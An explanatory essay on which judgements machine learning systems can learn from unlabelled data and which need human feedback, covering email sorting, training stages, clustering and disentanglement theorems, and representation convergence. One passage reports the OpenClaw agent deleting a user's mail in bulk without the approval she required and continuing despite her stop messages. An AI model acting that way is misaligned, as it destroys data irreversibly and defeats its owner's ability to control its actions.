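# Which judgements machine learning systems can extract from data alone and which require human feedback

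## What counts as learning a judgement from data alone

Machine learning programs derive their rules from data instead of having a person write them. Many of these rules are judgements, which sort or rank cases as relevant or irrelevant, true or false, better or worse. A program can learn some judgements from records that nobody has annotated, but others require people to say or show what they want. Researchers care which judgements need human input because annotation is slow and expensive, and systems increasingly do work that people cannot check reliably.

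Suppose a program receives the text of ten thousand unsorted emails in Italian and English, and nothing else. Sorting them by language is easy, because the two languages share few words and any method that groups messages by common vocabulary will separate them. The program can group emails by the sender's style in much the same way, using greetings, sentence length and punctuation. Finding topics takes a more complex method. In *How Many Folders Do You Really Need?*, Grbovic, Halawi and colleagues (2016) applied a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, to mail from Yahoo users. With the number of topics set to six, five had an obvious theme: career, shopping, travel, finance and social networks. The sixth was full of words like "today", "great" and "think", and its theme became clear only when the researchers looked at the senders. People had written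 most of its messages, while machines had generated most of the rest of the mail.

One popular folder, "mom and dad", fitted none of the six, and the model scored it as 55% finance, 31% human and 18% shopping. The folder's rule is clear to its owner, but it depends on the owner's relationship to the senders, which is hard to tell from the wording of a message. Bekkerman, McCallum and Huang, in *Automatic Categorization of Email into Folders*, describe the same problem in office mail, where folders often stand for unfinished tasks, project groups or particular recipients, and filing habits differ drastically between people.

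Whether an email is urgent or needs a reply depends even more on the inbox's owner. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) compared two outsiders' labels for 60 emails from one person's inbox with the owner's labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The outsiders scored 0.81 and 0.86 against the owner on the type of message (request, update, newsletter and so on), but only 0.15 and 0.05 on whether it needed a reply. The owner marked 18 of the 60 as needing one, while each outsider marked 5. Sixty emails is a small sample, but the 95% intervals for the two questions do not overlap, and the outsiders could see the sender, subject, date and body of each email. Lucca concludes that the "needs a reply" label reflects the owner's threshold more than any property of the text.

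Google's engineers ran into this with millions of users. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, give each message a score

s = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ

where the fᵢ are features of the message (how much of this sender's mail the recipient reads, for instance), the gᵢ are weights common to all users, and the wᵢ are corrections for one user. A message counts as important when s passes that user's threshold. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the common weights alone were wrong 45% of the time. Personal weights brought this down to 38%, and personal thresholds to 31%. People mostly mark a message when the program has got it wrong, so these rates overstate the everyday error, but the improvement at each step came from information about the individual.

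### The stages of training

Most experiments in this field now use language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next word of a text (strictly, each possible next word fragment). Developers build them in stages.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses most of the data. The model predicts the next word at every position in a large body of text, called a corpus. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. Formally, it minimises −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the total surprise at each word given the words before it. This is called *self-supervised learning* because the targets come from the text itself and nobody adds labels. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but is not necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because both patterns occur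 in the corpus.

*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers typically use requests paired with good responses that people wrote. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers don't have to supply the right answers, only a way to score outputs. In mathematics or programming, a proof checker or software tests can do the scoring. For most other work, people cannot rate millions of outputs, so developers collect a smaller number of human verdicts, usually on which of two responses is better, and train a *reward model* to predict those verdicts and score the outputs.

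Training after pretraining is usually called post-training, and the signals people give to shape a system (labels, demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, corrections, written principles) are usually called *human feedback*. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 took nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preferences.

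### Three readings of "data alone"

A claim that a system learned something "from data alone" can mean that it learned without labels, without feedback after pretraining, or without any human-made data.

*No labels* means that nobody annotated the training data for the task, but people can still have considerable influence on the result. The Yahoo topic model had no labelled messages, yet each of its "documents" pooled the contents of one of 100,000 folders that users had named and filled. The researchers also picked the number of topics. Fifty topics covered 81% of mail traffic and six covered about 70%, and they chose six because they wanted a short list of broad categories. They then named the topics themselves. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on labels generated by a language model, without human labels, and used it to train an assistant. But they had told the language model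 that the labels were for deciding which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

*No feedback after pretraining* means that the developers stop at the base model, so nobody gives it demonstrations, rankings or corrections. The corpus may still contain labels that people added for their own reasons, such as star ratings on product reviews, votes on forum answers and marks on exam scripts. Ordinary prose also contains many verdicts, in court opinions, advice columns, referees' reports and apologies for answering an urgent message late. If the owner of an inbox answered one thread within five minutes and left another for a month, the archive holds a record of what the owner thought pressing, even though the owner never labelled anything.

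Both readings still involve people. Wen and colleagues may be right that pretrained models have already learned rich representations of truthfulness and helpfulness, but their claim leaves open how much of that learning came from people calling things true or helpful in writing.

The reading *no human-made data at all* is far stricter. The standard example is a program that learns a board game only by playing against itself, though people still supplied the rules and chose winning as the goal. This reading hardly applies to sorting an inbox, because nearly all mail worth sorting is human-made data.

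### Forms of human input

Almost every system has had some human input, so it helps to ask which kinds. The table lists them roughly from least to most explicit.

| Form of input | What people do | With the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of corpus | Decide which data the system trains on | Include the sent mail, or leave it out |
| Architecture and objective | Decide what kinds of rule the system can learn and what training optimises | Fix the number of topics at six |
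| Task description | Name the judgement they want | "Find the emails about the kitchen renovation" |
| Examples | Attach the right answer to sample cases | Mark forty emails as urgent or not urgent |
| Demonstrations | Carry out the task themselves | Write replies for the system to imitate |
| Comparisons | Say which of two outputs is better | Pick the better of two draft replies |
| Written principles | State general rules for new cases | "Never archive anything from my lawyer" |

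The order is debatable in places. A task description is also explicit language, but it ranks higher because it only names a judgement, while a principle gives some guidance on how to make it. Comparisons can teach things that people would struggle to put into words. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes how researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people watch pairs of short clips and choose the one that looked better.

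How explicit a piece of human input is also tells us little about how much it helps. Lucca tested this by having models assign 352 emails to the owner's projects. When the models had only the project names, none got more than 29% right, which is worse than always guessing the most common project (33%). The owner then wrote one sentence about each project, and the best model reached 68%. A simple word-counting classifier trained on a few hundred of the owner's own project labels reached 76%, so the sentences provided most of the benefit of those labels. The real gap may be smaller, because Lucca had picked many of these emails for being hard for language models, and the owner saw the classifier's suggestion before labelling them. The descriptions helped some models far more than others. One small model improved only from 21% to 25%, so a description seems to help only if the system is already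 able to use it.

Behaviour, such as opening an email, does not fit the table well because it comes from people but is not meant to instruct a program. Priority Inbox treated opens and replies as signs of importance, but its engineers found that many users open plenty of mail that is "interesting" without being important. *Evaluating User Actions as a Proxy for Email Significance* compared actions with people's ratings of their own mail and found a positive correlation whose strength varied from person to person. Someone has to decide what opening an email is evidence of, and that decision belongs in the row for objectives.

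### Representing, selecting and acting

Three separate things have to go right before a system sorts an inbox the way its owner wants.

The system has to *represent* the judgement, meaning that something inside it must distinguish the cases. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures this for factual questions by taking all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and calculating the fraction in which a scoring method puts the correct one higher. If a score computed from the model's internal state ranks answers better than any score computed from its outputs, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge. The system also has to *select* the judgement, using it and no other for the task, and *act* on it, so that its final action follows from the judgement selected.

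Suppose the owner asks for the "important" emails. The system may represent which messages mention money, which come from frequent correspondents and which contain a deadline. If it ranks by money and the owner meant deadlines, it has selected the wrong feature, and representing deadlines better would not have helped. Wen and colleagues designed an experiment to force this failure. They invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one did, and told a model only to judge which poem was better. Their label-free method did no better than guessing. A language model with 70 billion parameters can surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in the poems or the instruction indicated that the reader's preference depended on it.

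Labels narrow the range of rules a system might learn, but they don't always single out the intended one. The Quanta article mentions an image classifier with suspiciously good results. Its labels were all correct, but it relied on how long each image file took to open, because the different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times.

A model can fail to act on a judgement that it has already learned. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered YES to every question on a yes-or-no test and so scored exactly 50%. The margin between its internal scores for YES and NO still ranked the cases well, but every margin fell on the YES side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. Getting a model to use a judgement it already represents, rather than teaching it a new one, is called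 *elicitation*, and here it required changing only one number.

The problem also occurs in larger models. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested seventeen fast decision models and one reasoning model on the choices that software agents face, and separately asked each model about the facts of the situation. In most cases where a model chose the wrong action, it had answered the factual questions correctly. Such cases made up a larger share of the errors in more accurate systems. Where the facts fully determined the right action, a few lines of code that combined the model's own answers corrected the mistake.

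Lucca's inbox shows why accurate labels are not enough. The word-counting classifier had the highest accuracy on every label, including urgency, "needs a reply" and "noise". But when the program turned those labels into actions, it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task. Gemma 4 26B, a general language model that was less accurate on every label, ignored 3. Against that, 19 of the 24 tasks Gemma created were useless, compared with 2 of the classifier's 7. To compare the two, Lucca writes the cost of a system as

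L = c·m + t + 0.5·d + n

where m counts missed emails, t useless tasks, d useless drafts and n noise left in the inbox. The price of a missed email is c. With the systems as they came, the classifier was cheapest for c below 6.7 and Gemma above it, though on 231 emails the differences in cost among the leading systems were not statistically significant. Only the owner can supply c, so even the step from label to action may need something from a person.

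Sometimes an agent does the wrong thing even though its owner has said exactly what she wants. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting mail in bulk and continued while she typed messages telling it to stop. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered "compaction", and the agent lost the instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that an agent can hold only so much text in its working memory, the context window, and that when the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail. When Yue later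 asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question had just restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence that the agent still had access to it during the deletions.

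## Why unlabelled data fit many judgements equally well

The owner of an inbox can sort the same emails by language, sender, project or urgency. All of these sortings fit the emails, so a program without labels needs something else to settle on one. This is its *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. A program that groups messages by common vocabulary finds languages because its designer had it count words. If its designer had made it group the emails by whether their character count was odd or even, it would have produced two useless groups.

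In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) makes the general argument with a graph. If a few measurements of pressure and volume lie on a straight line, they also lie on a wavy curve and on infinitely many other curves. Wherever the next measurement falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones, so the new point will be like the old ones in some way. The principle that the future resembles the past therefore rules out no next measurement until someone decides which curves count.

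### Three emails and eight predicates

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe turned this kind of argument into a theorem about classification. A simple example uses three emails. Let A be an invoice that arrived on Monday, B an invoice that arrived on Tuesday, and C a friend's note that arrived on Monday. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each email, and two predicates count as one if they are true of the same emails. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates.

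| Emails picked out | One way to describe them |
|---|---|
| None | An invoice and not an invoice |
| A | A Monday invoice |
| B | A Tuesday invoice |
| C | Not an invoice |
| A, B | An invoice |
| A, C | Arrived on Monday |
| B, C | An invoice or a Monday email, but not both |
| A, B, C | An email |

Every pair shares exactly two of the eight. A and B are both invoices and both emails, A and C both arrived on Monday and are both emails, and B and C share the last two rows. Every pair has the same count because, once both of its members are included, the only remaining choice is whether to include the third email.

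Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, gives the general proof. With n distinguishable objects there are 2ⁿ predicates. Any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, and each has another 2ⁿ⁻² that the other lacks. If resemblance is the number of shared predicates divided by the number that apply to at least one of the pair, it comes to

2ⁿ⁻² / (2ⁿ⁻² + 2ⁿ⁻² + 2ⁿ⁻²) = 1/3

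for every pair. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, since by this measure an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

Whether a category looks contrived depends on the features a program starts from. If it starts from "invoice" and "Monday", the category "an invoice or a Monday email, but not both" looks contrived and seems sensible to ignore. But if it starts from "Monday" and "mismatched", a single word for the emails in that category, it has to describe an invoice as "a Monday email or a mismatched one, but not both", and invoices look contrived instead. Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) grouped the ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

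Throwing out some predicates is not enough by itself. If we drop those that nothing satisfies, the counts for each pair stay the same. If we keep only the most specific ones ("is A", "is B", "is C"), no pair shares anything and every resemblance is zero. Blumson argues that some better-motivated restrictions from the philosophical literature fail too. He prefers to keep all the predicates and weight them by how natural or important they are. If "invoice" has a weight of 5 and every other predicate has a weight of 1, A and B share a total weight of 6 while the other pairs share 2. This makes the two invoices the most alike, as most people would expect, but we can't derive the weight of 5 from the three emails.

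Goodman doubted that anyone could fix such weights once and for all. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may compare bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their ownership and destination. Calling two bags similar is incomplete until someone specifies in what respect. The word "similar" then adds nothing, because bags that are similar in weighing 20 kilos are just bags that both weigh 20 kilos.

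He concluded that similarity explains very little in philosophy. Engineers have less reason to be pessimistic, because a program needs only a definite set of features and weights, and psychologists have built workable models of similarity in which the weights change with the context.

### From distances to groups

Even when the features and weights are fixed, so that any two emails have a definite distance between them, the distances don't determine the groups. Goodman gives an example of three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is common to all three, so it is unclear whether they make one group. A clustering method, which divides items into groups by their distances, needs its own rule for such cases.

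In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) treats a clustering method as a function f that takes a table d of distances between n points and returns a partition, which puts each point in exactly one group. He then states three conditions that we could reasonably require of such a function.

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number leaves the groups as they were, so f(αd) = f(d). Switching from inches to centimetres should make no difference.
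- *Richness*: for every possible partition, there are some distances that lead the method to return it.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together or stay put, and points in different groups move further apart or stay put, the groups remain the same.

No clustering method meets all three conditions. This is easy to prove for two points. There is only one distance between them, and rescaling can turn any positive distance into any other, so a scale-invariant method must always give the same answer. But richness requires the method to group the points together for some distances and separate them for others.

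With more points, the proof also needs consistency, and it uses groups inside groups. For example, emails can form threads, and several threads can make up a topic. By richness, the method returns the topics for some distances and the threads for others. By consistency, it must return the topics whenever emails on one topic are close enough and different topics are far enough apart, and a similar rule holds for threads with its own thresholds. Suppose the emails in a thread almost coincide, threads on one topic are a moderate distance apart, and topics are very far apart. With suitable numbers, the method has to return the topics. Multiplying every distance by a large enough factor keeps the emails within a thread close together but moves the threads far enough apart that the method has to return the threads, even though scale invariance requires the answer to stay the same.

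A clustering method can satisfy any two of the conditions, so the result is less damaging than it looks. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, a standard method that starts with every point in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups. Which condition fails depends on when the merging stops.

| Merging stops when | Condition given up |
|---|---|
| k groups remain | Richness |
| The closest groups are more than r apart | Scale invariance |
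| The closest groups are further apart than a fraction α of the largest distance | Consistency |

Every row contains a number that someone has to choose because it does not come from the distances. The Yahoo researchers made the same kind of choice when they set the number of topics to six.

Consistency is also the easiest condition to doubt. Kleinberg proves that k-means, a very common method, violates it. K-means picks k centres to minimise the squared distances from points to their nearest centre. In Kleinberg's example there are two groups, one large and one small. If the points of the large group draw together into two tight halves, k-means with k = 2 moves one centre into each half and leaves the small group without one. Consistency forbids this, but a person looking at the new arrangement could well agree that the large group has become two.

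Kleinberg therefore tried a milder condition that lets groups split when points move in this way. Still no method can satisfy all three conditions, but one can satisfy scale invariance and the milder condition while being able to produce every partition except the one that puts each point in its own group. If the new partition may be either finer or coarser than the old one, a method can satisfy all three conditions. His theorem is best taken as describing the trade-offs between methods.

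Choosing among these trade-offs still requires a purpose. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering* that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing what the user wants the groups for. Someone who wants to cancel subscriptions needs emails grouped by sender, while someone preparing a tax return needs invoices grouped by year. Their argument would hold even if Kleinberg's conditions were compatible, because a method could satisfy all of them and still return groups that don't serve the user's purpose.

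Von Luxburg and colleagues propose a taxonomy of clustering problems, so that applications with similar uses can share methods and tests. A person would have to identify what the clustering is for, but might not need to label any items.

### The factors behind the data

Many researchers who study learning without labels look for underlying quantities instead of groups. Photographs of an object differ because its size, position and lighting vary. Quantities like these are *latent variables*, which a model assumes or infers but nobody observes directly. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each variable has its own coordinate, so that changing only the object's size changes only one of the numbers that describe the image. Many hoped that programs could find such representations from images alone.

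Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without inductive biases. The idea of the proof is clearest with two independent Gaussian variables. Let z₁ stand for size and z₂ for brightness, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

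which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many samples is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and the new coordinates are

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Since u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², the variables u and v are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose the images come from a function g, so that x = g(z₁, z₂). Writing x = g((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2) gives a second model, with factors u and v, that generates exactly the same images with the same frequencies. But changing u alone alters both size and brightness. Images alone cannot determine whether the true factors are z₁ and z₂ or u and v, and any representation that disentangles one pair mixes the other.

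The theorem extends this to any number of factors d > 1 whose joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Infinitely many one-to-one maps f give f(z) the same distribution as z while ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j, so every new coordinate depends on every old factor. The factors need not be Gaussian. If they are two independent uniform variables, which fill a square, one can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair and then undo the stretching. Rotating the square directly would generally change its outline.

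Collecting more images doesn't help, because the two models would fit them equally well. The true factors are not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single them out.

The rotated coordinates keep all the original information, so the program can still recover size as (u − v)/√2. A modest number of images with their sizes marked should be enough to find that combination. Without those labels, the images provide no basis for selecting size over u.

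Locatello and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 models. They used six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. For each method they tried six settings of one hyperparameter (a number the developer sets before training) that controlled how strongly training favoured disentanglement. They trained every combination on seven data sets of simple images, using 50 random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The true factors behind every image were known, so they scored each model on six measures of disentanglement.

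On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and hyperparameter together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A good seed with a bad hyperparameter setting often beat a bad seed with a good one.

Luck would matter less if a developer could train fifty models and pick out the best one without labels. The researchers checked whether quantities available during training, such as the error in rebuilding the images, could identify the good models, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing settings on a data set with labels and reusing them on another. By the same measure of disentanglement, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials. The figure was 80.7% when they reused the settings on the same data set with a new seed, but choosing those settings required labels for that data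 set.

These percentages come from small images and a single family of networks, and the researchers fixed the six settings for each method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other settings. It is also unclear how useful disentanglement is, because the study found no reliable sign that more disentangled models needed fewer labelled examples to learn the true factors. This result is consistent with the point that a mixed representation can still contain all the information.

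### What makes the answer unique

None of these theorems implies that learning without labels must fail on real data. Watanabe's theorem gives every predicate the same weight, which no working program does. Kleinberg's is about methods that must handle every possible table of distances, and the disentanglement theorem allows any generative model with independent factors. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. The bias has to lead the model to one particular solution, and that solution has to be the true one for the kind of data at hand. If several networks share such a bias, they may well arrive at similar categories without labels.

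The bias people usually suggest is simplicity, which helps in some cases but not with the Gaussian factors above, because a network can absorb a rotation into its first-layer weights without becoming more complex. With uniform factors, stretching, rotating and unstretching is complicated, so a learner restricted to simple functions may never do it. Pierre Comon proved a precise version of this in 1994, showing that independent, non-Gaussian sources are identifiable when the observations are linear mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this guarantee generally disappears once the mixing can be nonlinear.

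One way to get it back is to use the order in which the data arrived. Return to size and brightness, and suppose that a camera records for two hours. In the first hour both factors have variance 1, and the cloud of points is round. In the second hour the variance of size rises to 4 while brightness stays at 1, which stretches the cloud along the size axis. The rotated coordinates now have covariance

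Cov(u, v) = (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5

and a correlation of −0.6. They were independent in the first hour and are not in the second. If the model requires its factors to be independent within each hour, it has to reject u and v. Of all possible rotations, only quarter turns pass the test, and they do no more than swap the two factors or flip their signs.

This example covers only rotations. In 2016 Hyvärinen and Morioka proved a result for nonlinear mixing. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to classify each observation by segment. The network can do this only by detecting what changes between segments. If the sources vary over time in enough different ways, applying a linear unmixing step to the network's features recovers each source, up to a transformation of that source alone. The time segment is an auxiliary variable,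 an extra observed quantity on which the distribution of the factors depends.

An agent that can intervene gets similar help. If a robot pushes a block and leaves the lamp alone, the block's position changes between the before and after images, but the lighting doesn't. Coordinates that mix position and lighting fit such pairs of images badly.

Whether this extra information counts as human input depends on where it comes from. A camera's clock records the order of the frames without anyone judging them, and a robot can push its own block. People have still shaped the corpus and the objective, because a researcher decided to keep the time stamps and assumed that the factors are independent within each segment. By contrast, a person who notes which photographs show the same object is providing a label, though an easier one to give than the object's exact size. Locatello and colleagues class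 such grouping information as weak supervision.

Time stamps could also help sort an inbox. Work mail decreases at weekends and private mail may not, so a program could use the day of the week to separate them. Time stamps are less likely to reveal the owner's threshold for replying, which need not affect when messages arrive.

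## Which categories models find without labels

Several researchers expect very different systems to learn the same categories without labels, because of the structure of real data and the biases that learners share. They also expect many of those categories to be ones people use.

Wentworth (2021) observes in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that most details of an object don't affect things far away from it. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room who wonders whether the lid will blow off only needs to know the pressure inside. Under his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most systems have short summaries like this that cover whatever matters far away, and these summaries are the concepts people typically use. A wide variety of learners should then find roughly the same ones.

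Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds can use different concepts. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the example of a prehistoric tribe near the equator that never sees snow and has no use for a concept of it. But he thinks natural concepts are approximately discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his work, separates the claim that many systems learn similar concepts from his mathematical description of those concepts, which could be wrong even if the claim is true.

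Wentworth wants to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that reliably identifies the abstractions in any environment. Until someone builds one, comparing existing networks is easier.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which we can treat as a point in space. Inputs that the network treats as similar get nearby points. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their embeddings converge on the same pattern of similarities, even if one network is trained only on images and another only on text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Images and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects.

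Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks learn similar representations. Every extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for networks that can do many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation. They may also have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Suppose that the world is a series of events, and that each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. A *contrastive* learner trains by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the learners in the proof give observations a and b the similarity

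log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If bread and butter turn up together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 8. Pictures and sentences record the same events, so the ratio is the same in both and the two learners end up with the same similarities. Rotating an embedding leaves all these similarities unchanged, which is why the result doesn't conflict with the theorem that images alone cannot identify the separate factors behind them.

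Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a photograph. Whether real networks converge therefore has to be tested empirically.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compared an image model with a language model using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image-caption pair, they found the k images that the image model placed closest to its image, and the k captions that the language model placed closest to its caption. They counted how many pairs were represented on both lists, divided by k, and averaged the results over all pairs to get the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. The score is 1 if the lists always match and 0 if they never overlap.

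Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2. The image model groups things that look alike, and the language model groups things that people write about in similar ways.

| Item | Nearest by image | Nearest by caption | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Eagle, penguin | Eagle, penguin | 2/2 |
| Eagle | Aeroplane, sparrow | Sparrow, penguin | 1/2 |
| Penguin | Dolphin, sparrow | Sparrow, eagle | 1/2 |
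| Dolphin | Penguin, aeroplane | Penguin, eagle | 1/2 |
| Aeroplane | Eagle, dolphin | Eagle, sparrow | 1/2 |

The score is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6, which is only slightly above chance, since two random choices from the four other items would score 0.5 on average. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 items and k = 10, which gives a chance level of about 0.01.

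Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, so on average they shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues did not determine whether this score reflects strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

### Coarse and fine agreement

With only 1,024 items, two models may choose the same neighbour because the set has no closer match. If it contains just one other car, both will probably pick it, whatever features of cars they track. With millions of items, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same type of car.

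In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and OpenLlama, a base language model. They kept the 1,024 original items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger sets. Between the original set and a set of 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The 15 million items came from a different collection, which could explain some of the drop, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets.

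When Koepke and colleagues let k, the number of neighbours compared, grow to 1% of the set, the overlap between image and text stayed stable. In a set of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, so this only shows that the models agree about broad regions. The advantage of stronger language models also depended on k. On a million items, it disappeared at k = 10 and came back at 1%.

They then had Google's Gemini write long captions for photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people have sorted into classes. For each model they ranked all pairs of items by the distance between their embeddings, and then correlated these rankings across models. The correlation between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between two closely related vision models. Lengthening the captions beyond 100–250 words did not raise the correlation further, so missing detail in the captions is unlikely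 to be the main reason it was low. The correlation between vision and language was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions along which the embeddings varied most, and fell to 0.55 when they restored the other directions.

Vision and language models were more similar at the level of whole classes. When Koepke and colleagues replaced each class by its average, the correlation between the two kinds of model was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Within single classes, it was still 77–85% of the correlation between vision models. The two kinds therefore seem to share some fine structure too, and the near-zero overlap on 15 million items exaggerates the difference between whole classes and individual items.

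### What survives correction for chance

Larger models can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Measures that compare all the similarities at once tend to give higher scores by chance when embeddings have more coordinates. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so the best score for the deeper models is more likely to be high by chance.

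Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that each image gets a random one. They repeat this many times, record the best score over all layers each time, and set a threshold c that shuffled data rarely exceed. A raw score s then becomes

max((s − c)/(1 − c), 0).

If s is 0.4 and c is 0.25, for example, the corrected score is 0.2.

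After this correction, global similarity largely stopped rising with model size. Image and text models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods contain about 1% of the items and so are still fairly coarse.

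Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures also differ in how they treat distance. Neighbour overlap, which is local, ignores exact distances, while their global measures depend on numerical similarities. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues separated these two differences by using a global measure that ignores exact distances. They built a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length, from the image embeddings and another from the text embeddings, then calculated the fraction of links that appeared in both. The agreement remained after correction and generally rose with model capability. When they also required linked items to be similar distances apart in both trees, agreement weakened both locally and globally. The embeddings seem to match more closely in which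 items they group together than in how far apart they place them.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) doubt that the spanning tree adds much, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the image and text models shared. They also show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend in global similarity. When they compared fixed layers instead, global similarity still rose with language-model size, so whether models converge globally remains an open question.

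Shi and colleagues attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours span a smaller distance in a larger set. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, because they wanted to test finer distinctions and identical representations would agree at every scale.

### Matching without paired examples

All these measures use images and captions that someone has already paired. Matching two sets of embeddings without knowing which points correspond is a much harder test. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them, and wants to translate the embeddings into the space of a known model.

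Jha and colleagues embedded a million passages with one model and a different million with another. Their method, vec2vec, learns maps in both directions through a shared space, while a second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. A map could produce realistic embeddings and still scramble the meanings, so training also requires that translating an embedding there and back returns it to where it started, and that translation preserves the similarities between embeddings. When they dropped either requirement for one pair of models, correct matches fell from 91% to zero.

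In tests on new passages, vec2vec's maps translated each embedding, and the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one in 82–100% of cases, depending on the models. Some of these results are less impressive than they look, because three of the five text models use the same underlying network, BERT, and their embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. Between models with different underlying networks, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, but vec2vec still matched 82–100% correctly.

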